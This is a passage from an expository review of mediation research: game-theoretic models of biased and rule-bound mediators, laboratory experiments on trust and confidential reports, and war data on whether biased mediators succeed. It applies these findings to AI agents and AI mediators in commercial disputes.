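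*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) gives an example from the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan. The American envoy Robert Gates gave both governments findings from US intelligence and war games, and told them that neither would gain from a war.

A large enough penalty for lying also keeps a mediator honest. In the simplified case, a lie spares the peace-only mediator a 6.9% risk of a fight. If a fight would cost it a $1,000 fee, the lie is worth $69, so the expected penalty must exceed $69. If auditors catch only one lie in ten, the penalty itself must exceed $690.

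Reputation alone may not provide this penalty, because the outcome does not expose the lie. If the mediator falsely tells A that B is strong, A demands 50, B accepts, and A never learns that B would have accepted 80. Somebody has to compare what the mediator said with the information it had at the time. That should be easier with software that keeps a log than with a person, provided the operator cannot edit the log.

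### A mediator that knows only what the parties tell it

Kydd takes the mediator's information as given. Salamanca, in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (2023), finds this unrealistic and suggests that Haig learned how determined Britain was by talking to the British government. When a mediator relies on the parties for its information, they may lie to it.

If the mediator in the simplified case knows nothing about B, it has to ask. Whether B is weak or strong, it would rather face a demand for 50 than for 80, because a weak B would get 50 points instead of 20 and a strong B would avoid a fight. So if one answer makes the lower demand more likely, B will give that answer whether or not it is true. Scrambling the answers before passing them on does not help, because B will still pick the one with the better odds of a lower demand. If the mediator promises to pass nothing on, B has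 no reason to lie, but A learns nothing. Either way, A demands 80 and they fight 40% of the time.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this argument. If the parties can reach an outcome through a mediator, they can also reach it by talking directly, whatever the mediator wants and however many private meetings it holds. The theorem assumes that the mediator has no information of its own and cannot change what is at stake, that each party can still reject the terms at the end, and that each side's private information is its own cost of fighting.

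The proof shows how two parties could replace a mediator. Each announces its cost of fighting and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two random numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other cannot steer the result. They use this result to draw an outcome with the same odds the mediator would have used. If either side departs from that outcome, both reject the deal and fight.

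This openness does no harm because the damage B would suffer in a fight affects only B. When A learns that a fight would hurt B badly, A's own prospects in a fight stay the same, so A still prefers any terms that it already preferred to fighting.

The theorem doesn't rule out a useful mediator. It compares what fully rational parties could achieve with and without one, and there may be several possible outcomes, some much worse than others. Real negotiators might miss the best one, and a mediator could suggest it. Fey and Ramsay also note that a mediator can help in games where the parties mainly need to coordinate. Their argument doesn't apply to a mediator that can gather its own information. In the $1,000 dispute over customer records, a mediator that could test the original data for corruption would know something that neither agent had told it.

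### Truthful reporting as a constraint

People lie to a mediator when they gain by it. Mechanism design, the branch of game theory that works out rules for parties with private information, therefore requires rules under which each party does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying, given that the other tells the truth.

*Myerson Mechanism Design*, a section from an older edition of the textbook *Games and Information*, illustrates this with an example from the economist Roger Myerson. A seller has 100 units of a good. High-quality units are worth $40 each to the seller and $50 to the buyer, and low-quality units are worth $20 and $30. The buyer cannot tell which quality the units are. Trading all 100 units would be best in either case, but the seller will admit to low quality only if doing so lets it sell more units.

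Suppose the price is halfway between the two values, at $25 for low quality and $45 for high. A seller who admits its goods are low quality sells 100 units at a profit of $5 each, or $500. If it falsely claims high quality, it makes $25 on each unit. The buyer therefore cannot take more than 20 units from a seller who claims high quality, or lying would be more profitable. When the quality really is high, 80 units go unsold. This waste is needed to keep the seller honest, and a mediator has to find a rule that minimizes it.

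### Confidential reports and blurred proposals

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a mediator can sometimes do this better than the parties can on their own. The mediator hears each side in confidence and makes a proposal that doesn't always reveal what the other side said.

The formulas give exact rules for particular cases. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. Each side is strong with probability 0.4 and otherwise weak, and only that side knows which it is. In a fight, evenly matched sides get 40 points each, while a strong side gets 60 against a weak side's 20. A strong side therefore expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 points from a fight, so it turns down an even split of 50. If the sides exchange no information, the chance of peace is at most 60%.

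The table compares the best rule for a mediator with the best rule for direct talk in which both sides announce their strength openly and truthfully.

| What the two sides report | Mediator's proposal | Result of direct talk |
|---|---|---|
| Both "weak" | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One "strong", one "weak" | 60–40 for the strong side (75%) or 50–50 (25%) | 60–40 for the strong side |
| Both "strong" | 50–50 (37.5%) or no proposal and a fight (62.5%) | 50–50 (16.7%) or a fight (83.3%) |
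| Chance of peace | 90% | 86.7% |

Under the mediator's rule, a weak side averages 47 points if it tells the truth. If it claims to be strong, it does better against a weak opponent but risks a fight against a strong one. Its average is still 47, so it gains nothing by lying.

A strong side must also be willing to accept 50–50 when the mediator proposes it. It would refuse if it knew its opponent was weak, because it could get 60 by fighting. But the mediator also proposes 50–50 when both sides are strong, and given how often each situation arises, the opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong. Fighting would therefore get the strong side 50 on average (60 against a weak opponent and 40 against a strong one), so it has no reason to refuse.

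When the two sides talk directly, a strong side knows when it faces a weak one and insists on 60. This gives a weak side more reason to claim to be strong, and the only way to discourage that is to have more fights when both sides claim to be strong.

Hörner and colleagues also compare the mediator with an arbitrator who has the same goal of limiting fights but can enforce a decision. In this example, the arbitrator would award a strong side 57.5 points against a weak one. The strong side would reject that award if it could, since fighting would bring it 60. The mediator sometimes proposes 60 for the strong side and sometimes 50, which also averages 57.5. Both have a 90% chance of securing peace, so in this model the power to impose terms does not make peace more likely.

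In this example, direct talk raises the chance of peace from 60% to 86.7%, and the mediator adds only another 3.3 points. If each side is strong with probability 0.45, the mediator adds about eight points (93% against 85%). If that probability is a third or less, the mediator adds nothing, and if it is a half or more, both sides accept an even split without one. When fights do more damage, a mediator can help even if the probability is below a third.

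Hörner and colleagues compared the mediator mainly with short exchanges of messages, and they do not rule out that longer ones would do better. AI agents can easily exchange thousands of messages, so a mediator could help them less than this comparison suggests. Researchers have separately tested in the laboratory whether people in a dispute work out that honesty is in their interest.

### Why the two results differ

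According to Hörner and colleagues, Fey and Ramsay found no benefit from confidential reports because they modeled a dispute in which each side hides its own cost of fighting. In *Mediation and Peace*, each side instead hides its strength, which affects what both sides can expect from a fight. A party that learns its opponent is weak is then keener to fight, so a mediator can prevent some fights by keeping that party in doubt about its opponent's strength.

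The $1,000 dispute could involve both kinds of secret. The supplier might be short of cash and want to avoid paying an arbitrator. If the buyer's agent finds out, it may bargain harder, but its chance of winning in arbitration stays the same. The supplier might also have no evidence that the input data were corrupt. If the buyer's agent learns that, it will expect to win in arbitration and may reject terms it would otherwise have accepted. By this reasoning, confidential reports are more useful when the secret is about the strength of a case than when it is about how much a side can afford.

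### Why the mediator must keep to its rule

Under the rule in the table, the mediator is supposed to walk away 62.5% of the time when both sides report that they are strong, even though it knows that both would accept an even split, since each expects only 40 points from a fight. A mediator that wants peace will be tempted to propose that split instead.

If the mediator always gave in instead of quitting, a weak side could claim to be strong without risking a fight. Its average from lying would rise to 54.5 points, compared with 47 from telling the truth. Weak sides would then lie, and the reports would be worthless. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may be no more effective than direct talk.

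Kydd had raised this as an objection to the whole approach. The mediator in such models, he wrote, is "really an automaton, not an actor with preferences and beliefs", and a diplomat who wants peace cannot credibly threaten to let a war happen. The objection is weaker for software, because an AI mediator could run a published rule, with an ordinary program making the random draws. The parties would still have to be sure that the published rule was the one in use and that the operator would not step in to save a deal. A platform that earns a fee for each settlement would have a reason to step in.

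The parties can also undermine the rule. When the mediator quits, each side can infer that the other also claimed to be strong, and they could simply agree on an even split themselves. Software agents could do that within seconds. If they expect to, the mediator's quitting is no threat, and weak sides will lie from the start. A contract might deal with this by sending the case straight to arbitration when the mediator quits and barring any further settlement, although firms may be reluctant to give up the chance to settle.

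A mediator bound to a rule also has less need for the bias that Kydd found necessary. In Salamanca's model, one side has information and the other makes a decision. The mediator takes a confidential report from the informed side and recommends a decision to the other, following a rule that both know. The rule must make it best for the informed side to tell the truth and for the deciding side to follow the recommendation. For most settings of the model, it makes no difference which side the mediator favours. It can matter when the two sides' interests diverge much more in one situation than in another. A mediator that favours the informed side may then pass on no information, while one that favours the deciding side can still help.

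*Biased Mediation*, a theory of how disputants choose mediators, likewise finds that once both sides have accepted a biased mediator, it can be as good as an unbiased one at keeping the peace. The favoured side gets a larger share, and the other side gets a better chance of a peaceful settlement.

A binding rule need not be honest, though. In the simplified version of Kydd's case, the peace-only mediator could announce that it will say "strong" whenever its information points that way, and also 35% of the time when its information points to a weak B. On hearing "strong", A would then put the chance that B is strong at 60%, just high enough for A to settle for 50. The chance of a fight would fall to 2.6%, from 4% under full honesty. But A would average 60 points, the same as with no mediator, so its principal could reasonably ask why A should take part.

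### A limit that applies to every mediator

Even a trusted mediator with a binding rule cannot secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for a buyer and a seller whose valuations are private. The proof assumes that the ranges of their possible valuations overlap, that the valuations are independent, that any value within each range is possible, that both sides are risk-neutral, and that each can refuse to take part once it knows its own valuation.

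The theorem covers every procedure, including one with any number of private meetings, because of a result called the revelation principle. For any negotiation in which both sides bluff as well as they can, a mediator could ask each side in confidence for its true valuation, work out how each would have bluffed, and carry out the deal or impasse that would have resulted. Neither side would gain by lying to this mediator, because the mediator already bluffs for each side as well as that side could. Studying only the procedures in which honest reporting is in each side's interest is therefore enough to find the limits of all procedures.

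Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at anything from $0 to $1,000, with every value equally likely. A trade is worthwhile half the time. Under the best possible rule, the item changes hands only when the buyer values it at least $250 more than the seller does, which happens about 28% of the time. The rule misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable, so it still captures 84% of the possible gains.

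The parties can reach this limit without a mediator. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a procedure in which both name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a valuation of $300 will ask for $450, and a buyer with a valuation of $500 will offer about $417. They miss a deal worth $200 because each held out for a better price. No mediator could do better on average in this example without a subsidy.

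Securing every worthwhile trade takes a subsidy of about $167 per pair of traders, which is as much as the trades themselves are worth on average. To make honesty profitable, the rule has to give each side the whole gain from any trade that its honesty makes possible, so it pays out twice the gain the trade produces.

A settlement is also a kind of trade, in which the supplier pays the buyer to drop its claim. The theorem does not apply if everyone knows that there is a deal both sides would accept. If the buyer would never insist on more than $500 and the supplier would always pay at least $600, a mediator can propose $550 without asking either of them anything. The difficulty arises when neither agent can be sure that acceptable terms exist, as in the version where the supplier would pay only $400. The theorem fits disputes over private costs best, because information about the strength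 of a case would affect both sides' valuations.

The limit does not apply in every case. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which each side has only two possible valuations and a single fixed price secures every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that full efficiency is possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. This may not help an AI agent told only to get the most money on average. The paper also cites earlier work in which full or nearly full efficiency is possible with many buyers and sellers, or with a third party that can absorb losses on some deals.

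A platform could be that third party and pay for some settlements out of its general fees. It could instead require traders to accept a settlement procedure before any dispute arises. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier researchers had found procedures that secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but some parties expect to lose under these procedures once they know their own valuation. Those parties would have to stay in, giving up the right to walk away that they have in ordinary mediation.

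## Laboratory experiments on bias, trust and confidential messages

Laboratory experiments, mostly with students, can test whether people respond to mediators as game theory predicts. Researchers can tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that the mediator is on their side and tell the rest that it is against them.

A party can accept a mediator, meaning it thinks the mediator is fair and is willing to work with it, without following the mediator's advice. Even if both parties follow some of the advice, they may not settle. Experiments often measure only one of these three outcomes, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

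Perceived bias is a party's belief that the mediator favours one side, whether or not that is true. In a 1987 experiment, Welton and Pruitt found that disputants who thought the mediator was biased against them were less accepting of the mediator and less influenced by the mediator.

### Whose side the mediator is on

A mediator can share a party's interests or make proposals that favour that party. *General Alignment and Overt Support in Biased Mediation* (Wittmer, Carnevale and Walker, 1991) varied these two kinds of bias separately. "General alignment" was whose interests the mediator shared, so the mediator's own payoff either rose or fell as the participant's rose. "Overt support" was whether the mediator's proposals favoured the participant, the opponent or neither.

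Participants mistrusted favourable proposals from a mediator aligned with the other side and found that mediator less acceptable. Wittmer and colleagues call this the Trojan horse effect. In the $1,000 dispute over customer records, if a mediator run by the supplier's platform proposed a $590 refund, the buyer might wonder what the supplier was hiding. The experiment also suggested that an unfavourable proposal does less damage when it comes from a mediator on one's own side.

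A later experiment by Carnevale and Arad, described in Carnevale and Choi's *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, found a similar cushioning effect. University students negotiated with the help of a mediator that was really a computer program. They rated mediators that made even-handed suggestions as the fairest, and the mediator's behaviour mattered more than its initial alignment. A mediator that students expected to side with their opponent became more acceptable when its proposals were clearly even-handed. This is consistent with the Trojan horse effect, because people are suspicious of an offer from a supposed enemy when it is generous but reassured when it is balanced.

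Parties and outsiders may also disagree about which mediators deserve trust. *From the Field to the Laboratory*, by Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, describes a 1994 experiment in which pro-Israeli and neutral students read a proposal for settling the conflict over Jerusalem. The proposal was either even-handed or favourable to Israel, and the experimenters attributed it to the president of the American Jewish Congress, the president of the Arab League or the Swiss prime minister. Neutral students judged the source's trustworthiness by how balanced the proposal was, while pro-Israeli students judged it by how well the proposal suited Israel. The experiment had no pro-Arab group, but the result suggests that parties may not trust an AI mediator just because an auditor has certified it as balanced.

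An unfriendly third party sometimes makes agreement more likely. In two experiments reported in *The Effects of Partisan 3rd Parties on Negotiator Behavior and Outcome Perceptions*, Conlon and Ross (1993) told participants before the negotiation that the third party had ties either to their own side or to their opponent's. Participants who expected an unfriendly third party lowered their expectations, which made agreement more likely. They were also more satisfied afterwards with the outcome and the third party.

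But the third party in these experiments imposed a settlement, so it was an arbitrator rather than a mediator. Fear of a hostile ruling gives negotiators a reason to settle early, but they can turn down a hostile mediator's proposal. Even with an arbitrator, the effect could cancel out. If both sides in the $1,000 dispute believe the arbitrator favours the supplier, the buyer will accept less, but the supplier will also offer less. Agreement becomes easier only if the buyer lowers its estimate of the buyer's chances by more than the supplier does.

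### Accepting a mediator and following its advice

The proposal worth most to both sides can look less fair than an even split. Conlon, Carnevale and Ross (1994), in *The Influence of Third Party Power and Suggestions on Negotiation*, simulated a dispute within an organisation and compared several kinds of suggestion. When the third party suggested terms with the highest possible value to both sides, participants found it more acceptable. When it suggested an obvious compromise of equal value to each, they thought it fairer and relied more on reasoned argument and offers of exchange. In the $1,000 dispute, a corrected file and a small refund might be worth more to both sides than a $500 refund, even though splitting the fee equally looks fairer.

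When the terms favoured the opponent, participants saw the third party as more biased and less acceptable, and they sent more assertive messages. The experiment also varied whether the third party could impose a settlement. This power changed how participants saw the situation, including how much they wanted the third party involved, but had little effect on their offers.

A mediator's competence might matter as much as its impartiality. A 1980 simulation of labour bargaining with 140 participants varied how competent and how impartial the mediator seemed. Arnold, in *The effect of mediator credibility on disputants' perceptions and behaviors*, studied competence more closely. Participants represented student employees in talks with student managers, and received recommendations from a mediator presented as an expert or a novice. The recommendations were good for both sides, a plain compromise,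 or poor for both sides.

Participants found the supposed expert much more acceptable and trustworthy, but the expert label changed how much they conceded only when the recommendation was poor. Perhaps good advice persuades people whoever gives it, and they rely on the adviser's reputation only when the advice is doubtful. The label probably led participants to concede more. If so, an AI mediator with a strong reputation could do harm when its advice is bad.

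Negotiators sometimes follow a mediator's suggestion because it lets them give ground without seeming weak. Carnevale and Choi report that the earliest laboratory studies of mediation, in the late 1960s, found that negotiators could accept a mediator's suggestion without losing their sense of strength, especially when time was short and the negotiation hostile. Putnam and colleagues describe related experiments in which negotiators made more threats and used other tough tactics when the people they represented could watch them. An AI agent whose principal can read every message is constantly observed in this way. Whether that makes it tougher probably depends on its instructions.

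### When help looks like bias

Mediators and parties can see the same behaviour differently. In *Mediator behavior and interest*, Conlon (1989) had some participants act as mediators and choose which messages to send, while others acted as disputants and received such messages. The study tested a theory that links a mediator's strategy to its concern for the parties and to how likely it thinks agreement is. The theory fitted the receivers' perceptions better than the senders'. Conlon's explanation is that observers attribute behaviour to a person's character, while the person acting often attributes it to circumstances. By the same logic, a mediator may see extra help for a nervous party as necessary, while the other party sees it as favouritism.

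*Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) analyses a videotape of a real small-claims mediation in which this seems to have happened. Sheila said that Doreen had failed to return a CD player and $250, and Doreen denied having either. At the start Doreen was calm and attentive, while Sheila fiddled with her belongings and avoided eye contact. The mediator may have concluded that Sheila needed help. The mediator asked questions that kept Sheila's account moving, then invited Doreen to "respond" and to tell the story "as she sees it". She also asked about the stress on Sheila but not on Doreen.

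Doreen complained about this, and about Sheila getting two turns to speak. The mediator said she was not taking sides, the two of them argued, and the mediator ended the hearing. She was an experienced professional and said nobody had accused her of bias before.

Garcia and colleagues did not try to establish whether the mediator was biased, and one case out of thirty taped sessions cannot show how often help backfires. They suggest that mediators could tell both parties in advance that one may need extra help, and discuss any complaint of bias in a private meeting. An AI mediator could easily ask both sides the same opening question. It would still have to decide whether to help a poorly designed agent make its case, and the other agent's principal might object after reading the transcript.

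Parties who suspect bias may also be right. *Identity-b(i)ased Intervention of Third Parties* (Loschelder, Bündgens and Trötschel, 2012) reports two studies of mediation-arbitration, in which the third party first mediates and can later impose a decision. Third parties favoured the disputant who shared their affiliation.

### A test of confidential messages

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested the prediction by Hörner and colleagues that confidential reports to a mediator can make peace more likely. The experiment had 144 participants, mostly undergraduates, in 12 sessions.

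Two players divided 100 points. Each was strong or weak and knew only their own type. If they failed to agree, they fought and the prize shrank to 70 points. Evenly matched players got 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one took all 70. In half the sessions a player had a one-in-two chance of being strong, and in the other half a one-in-three chance.

Every participant played under several arrangements, with a new partner each round. In direct talk, each player claimed to be strong or weak, or stayed silent, and then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. With the computer mediator, players sent the same kind of message confidentially to the computer, which either proposed a division or quit. If either player rejected a proposal, a fight followed. The computer followed the rule that is best in theory, which was shown on a screen throughout.

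When half the players were strong on average, the rule was as follows:

- If both players said they were weak, the computer proposed 50–50.
- If only one said it was strong, the computer proposed 70–30 in that player's favour five times in eight and 50–50 otherwise.
- If both said they were strong, the computer proposed 50–50 half the time and quit otherwise.

The other version of the rule was harsher, because a weak player has more to gain by bluffing when fewer players are strong. The computer always quit when both players claimed to be strong. When only one did, it proposed a 70–30 split three times in four and quit the rest of the time.

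In another arrangement, other participants acted as mediators without a fixed rule. They earned 60 points if both players accepted their proposal, 40 for quitting and 20 if either player rejected the proposal.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
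| Peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **A third of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

The computer mediator roughly doubled the share of weak players who admitted their weakness. Strong players were mostly honest under every arrangement. But peace was no more frequent with the mediator than in direct talk, and the small differences between the two in the table are not statistically significant.

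Peace was least common with human mediators. They had no training, and the players could not know what rule a mediator would follow. When both players claimed to be strong, the human mediators quit less often than the computer, especially in the sessions with fewer strong players. Weak players were also less honest with the human mediators than with the computer, as theory predicts for mediators without a binding rule.

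### Why honesty did not bring peace

Like the rule in the earlier example from Hörner and colleagues, the computer's rule leaves no margin for error. When half the players are strong and everybody else behaves as the theory assumes, a weak player does equally well by lying or telling the truth, and a strong player does equally well by accepting or rejecting an even split. If 40% of weak players claim to be strong, the chance that a strong player offered an even split faces a weak opponent rises from 43% to 46%. Fighting is then worth about 51 points instead of 50, which is enough to make rejection the better choice.

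A strong player also has more reason to reject an even split when other strong players are likely to reject it. Accepting makes a difference only if the opponent accepts too, and the opponents who accept will then be mostly weak players, whom a strong player would rather fight. If every strong player rejected even splits, the rate of peace would fall from 87.5% to 56%, even if all players were completely honest.

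That is close to the observed 55%, but the fights had more than one cause. Weak players who claimed to be strong made the computer quit more often, and strong players who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the even splits they received.

These departures from the theory did little harm to the players who made them. In the same sessions, 93% of strong players and 64% of weak ones lost less than 5% by not choosing their best strategy. Casella and colleagues also ruled out random play. Small departures by many participants still caused a lot of fights.

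The harsher rule, used when fewer players were strong, was less fragile. Its proposals revealed what the other side had said, so a few lies did not give honest strong players a reason to reject an offer. Peace still fell short, partly because some strong players claimed to be weak or stayed silent and then rejected an even split. They lost nothing by doing this, since a strong player gets 70 from a weak opponent whether it fights or accepts a 70–30 split. But the weak opponent got nothing instead of 30.

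AI agents that calculate better than the students did might not settle more disputes. When half the players were strong, there was so much lying that the theory predicts strong players would reject every even split, but they accepted almost 60% of them. An AI agent that noticed the one-point gain from rejecting and always took it would cause more fights than the students did, unless the agents were also more honest.

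Casella and colleagues suggest changing the rule so that honesty and acceptance are clearly the better choices. For example, suppose half the players are strong. If only one player claims to be strong, the mediator could propose an even split 20% of the time and a 70–30 split the other 80%. If both claim to be strong, it could propose an even split 30% of the time and quit the other 70%. In theory, the chance of peace would drop from 87.5% to 82.5%. But a weak player would average 1.5 points more by telling the truth than by lying, and a strong player would still do at least as well by accepting even splits as by rejecting them, as long as no more than a quarter of weak players lied. A mediator for real disputes probably needs a similar margin.

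*Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019), an earlier experiment, had a somewhat better result. In its game, one player has information and the other has to act on it. With direct talk, informed players at first revealed more than the theory predicted, but they drifted towards messages that revealed nothing. With mediation, they moved towards messages that revealed the truth, though they still revealed less than predicted. Payoffs were moderately higher with mediation. The players had no peace deal to reject in this game, so more honesty could improve the result directly.

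A larger test of a rule-based mediator is under way. In *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt (2026) plan to compare such a mediator with free bargaining among 480 participants, who will each play ten rounds. They will measure honesty separately from whether participants reach agreement, and will test whether the results change when participants can see each other's gender. The study is due to end in March 2027.

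### Does mediation work only for those who trust it?

In an experiment with human mediators, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux (*When Does Mediation Work?*, 2026) also found no overall gain in agreement. Participants did a task in which it was unclear whether the better performer had worked harder or been luckier. Relative performance determined what each member of a pair would get if the two failed to agree. Some pairs then bargained alone. Others received a mediator's recommendation, a mediator's view of what was fair, or a recommendation combining several mediators' views.

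Mediation did not systematically increase agreement, save time or make outcomes fairer. But in preliminary results, participants who trusted the mediator reached more agreements than those who bargained alone. They also agreed faster and on fairer terms, especially when the recommendation combined several mediators' views.

This is weak evidence that trust makes mediation work, because the experimenters assigned mediation but not trust. Suppose half of all pairs are easygoing and settle 80% of the time, the other half are stubborn and settle 40% of the time, and mediation has no effect. Pairs without a mediator will settle 60% of the time. If the easygoing pairs are the ones who trust the mediator, pairs with a trusted mediator will settle 80% of the time, and mediation will seem to have raised their settlement rate by 20 points.

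The stubborn pairs would seem to do 20 points worse with a mediator, and the average effect would be zero, roughly what Brunetti and colleagues found overall. Mediation may really help people who trust the mediator and harm those who don't, but the comparison cannot separate this from a difference in temperament. People asked about trust after the mediation may also say they trust the mediator because they have just got a good deal.

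A fairer comparison would first measure how willing all participants are to trust a mediator, including those who will bargain without one, and then compare trusting pairs with and without mediation. Better still, experimenters could vary trust at random, for example by showing only some participants a mediator's good record. The experiments on alignment similarly assigned the mediator's sympathies, but they mostly measured what participants thought of the mediator and its proposals.

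## Data from wars on whether biased mediators succeed

Wars provide evidence on mediators with real biases in high-stakes disputes. The mediators are often governments that have armed, traded with or publicly supported one side. Political scientists have recorded hundreds of mediation attempts and compared mediators who had such ties with those who did not.

Mediation between states has a modest raw success rate. Bakaki, Böhmelt and Bove, in *Barriers to Coordination?*, use a list of 244 disputed claims between states from 1816 to 2001. Mediators made 532 attempts to settle 132 of these claims. In 219 attempts, or 41%, the parties complied with an agreement or settled the whole claim. Nobody knows how many of those claims would have been settled without a mediator.

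### How researchers measure bias and success

Researchers usually infer a mediator's bias from its past behaviour. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013) classifies mediators in civil wars by whether they had supported the government or the rebels. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) uses data that rank mediators on a five-point scale, based on their public statements and their economic, political or military aid, or on past relations when that evidence is unclear. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* (Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues) looks at how much a mediator trades with a party and how similar their alliances are.

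A mediator can also have ties to both sides. In *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, Menninga (2024) explains that the political scientist Burcu Savun separated absolute bias, a mediator's leaning towards one side taken alone, from relative bias, which compares its relations with both. A state that gave a government $100 million and the rebels $90 million would have a strong absolute bias towards each but little relative bias. Savun argued that relative bias matters more for the outcome. But a relative measure gives the same score to a mediator with equally close ties to both sides and one with no ties to either, and the two may behave very differently.

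The parties may disagree with researchers about whether a mediator is biased. In Sri Lanka, Norway had to support the Tamil Tigers' peace organisation to make talks between unequal sides workable, and Svensson reports that people then saw Norway as partial to the rebels.

Mediation by teams also makes the results harder to interpret, because Svensson counts a mediation as biased if any of the mediators is. If each mediator independently had a 30% chance of having ties to one side, a lone mediator would count as biased 30% of the time and a team of four 76% of the time. Large teams would therefore be overrepresented among the biased mediations, and any effect of team size could look like an effect of bias.

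Researchers also define success in several ways. Menninga's *Multiparty Mediation* measures whether the parties reached an agreement, whether it survived the difficult first two months, and whether peace lasted. Other studies look at what a treaty contains. A mediator could do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

### The case for biased mediators

Savun found that close ties make a mediator more credible and more successful, according to Crescenzi and colleagues. Trade was a central part of Savun's measure of bias.

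Svensson found that in civil wars from 1989 to 2003, mediators biased towards the government were particularly effective at bringing about negotiated settlements. According to Menninga's summary of this research, mediators biased towards the rebels had no effect on whether the sides reached an agreement.

Svensson explains the difference by which side has more trouble making a believable promise. A peace deal gives rebels new recognition and power, which the government may fear they will exploit. Rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator who sympathises with the government. The government is already recognised and usually stronger, so signing gives it less that it could later misuse.

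Biased mediators also seem to produce different treaties from neutral ones. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009) analysed 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004 and found that those from biased mediation were more likely to include power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions on justice. Svensson argues that a neutral mediator mainly wants the war to end and so hurries the parties towards a deal, while a biased one wants terms that protect its own side. Mediators who favoured rebels were more likely than neutral ones to bring political power sharing and security guarantees, and those who favoured governments were more likely to bring territorial power sharing and amnesties for the government side.

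Whether these treaties are better is debatable. An amnesty may make leaders more willing to stop fighting, but as Svensson acknowledges, it also lets people who abused human rights go free. A power-sharing clause is of little use if nobody carries it out, yet according to an article on the international relations website E-IR, scholars who favour biased mediation judge it almost solely by the peace deals it produces.

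Comparing only signed agreements can also mislead. Suppose biased mediators work on 100 wars and get 30 agreements, 18 of which include power sharing. Neutral mediators work on 100 similar wars and get 50 agreements, 20 of which include it. Power sharing would appear in 60% of the biased mediators' agreements and only 40% of the neutral mediators', even though the neutral mediators got more agreements overall and more that included power sharing.

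### The case for impartial mediators

Rauchhaus found that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones, in a game-theoretic model and in data on conflicts. The data divide each dispute into phases, such as before any use of force, during fighting and after settlement, so he could relate a third party's actions to what happened next. He separated "light" mediation, such as carrying messages and clarifying the issues, from "heavy" mediation, which includes drafting and promoting a plan. Mediation that addressed the parties' lack of information was highly effective, and mediation outperformed other kinds of intervention, including coercion.

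This seems to contradict Kydd, who argued that a party will believe a call for restraint only from a mediator on its own side, but impartiality means different things in the two models. Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care who gets what. In Rauchhaus's model, an impartial mediator may prefer a particular division of the prize, as long as that division lies between the two deals under consideration.

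In the earlier simplified case, side A can demand 50 points out of 100, which side B always accepts, or 80, which only a weak B accepts. Suppose the mediator wants A to get 70 and dislikes each point above or below that equally. It thinks each side is equally likely to win everything in a fight, so the result would be 50 points from its ideal on average. As before, its information about B is right 90% of the time.

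When that information suggests that B is weak, the result is on average about 13 points from the mediator's ideal if A demands 80, and 20 points away if A demands 50. When it suggests that B is strong, the figures are 44 and 20. The mediator therefore wants A to demand 80 only when B is probably weak, so A can believe the mediator's reports. This mediator is impartial by Rauchhaus's definition, but by Kydd's it leans towards A because it would rather see A get 80 than 50.

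In this example, some mediators in the impartial range are not believable. If the mediator's ideal were 60, it would prefer a demand for 50 whatever it had learned, so it would always report that B was strong.

As in Kydd's model, a mediator here can be too biased to be useful. Suppose a mediator wants A to get all 100 points and loses nothing in a fight. Even when B is probably strong, demanding 80 leaves A an average of 46 points short of 100, while demanding 50 leaves it 50 short. The mediator would therefore always urge A to hold out for 80, which makes its advice worthless. Rauchhaus calls this the provocateur effect and notes that it would shrink and eventually disappear if the mediator also suffered losses from war. In this example, losing just over five points per fight is enough to make the mediator honest.

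Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, also argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. His support is qualitative, and he says it suggests only that the claim is plausible, so it is weaker evidence than a statistical comparison would be. But his argument raises an important question about who becomes a mediator.

Crescenzi and colleagues accept Kydd's argument but add that a neutral mediator can be credible if it is likely to be caught lying. In disputes over territory, seas and rivers in the Western Hemisphere from 1816 to 2001, third parties succeeded more often when the disputants belonged to more of the same international organisations, and when the third parties were democracies, whose press and politicians can expose a lie. In 1852, for example, the US Senate demanded the instructions of an American envoy who was mediating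 between Haiti and St. Domingo. The *New York Times* printed them in full, including the conditions under which he should threaten Haiti with a blockade. This made it harder for the envoy to deceive St. Domingo, and an operator could publish an AI mediator's instructions for the same reason.

The two camps are therefore partly answering different questions. Svensson studied whether governments and rebels signed a deal and what it contained, and he attributes his results mainly to the difficulty of trusting promises. Rauchhaus studied whether better information prevents fighting and leads to settlement. Both sets of findings could be right if biased mediators are better at making promises credible and impartial mediators are better at conveying information.

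### Which conflicts get which mediators

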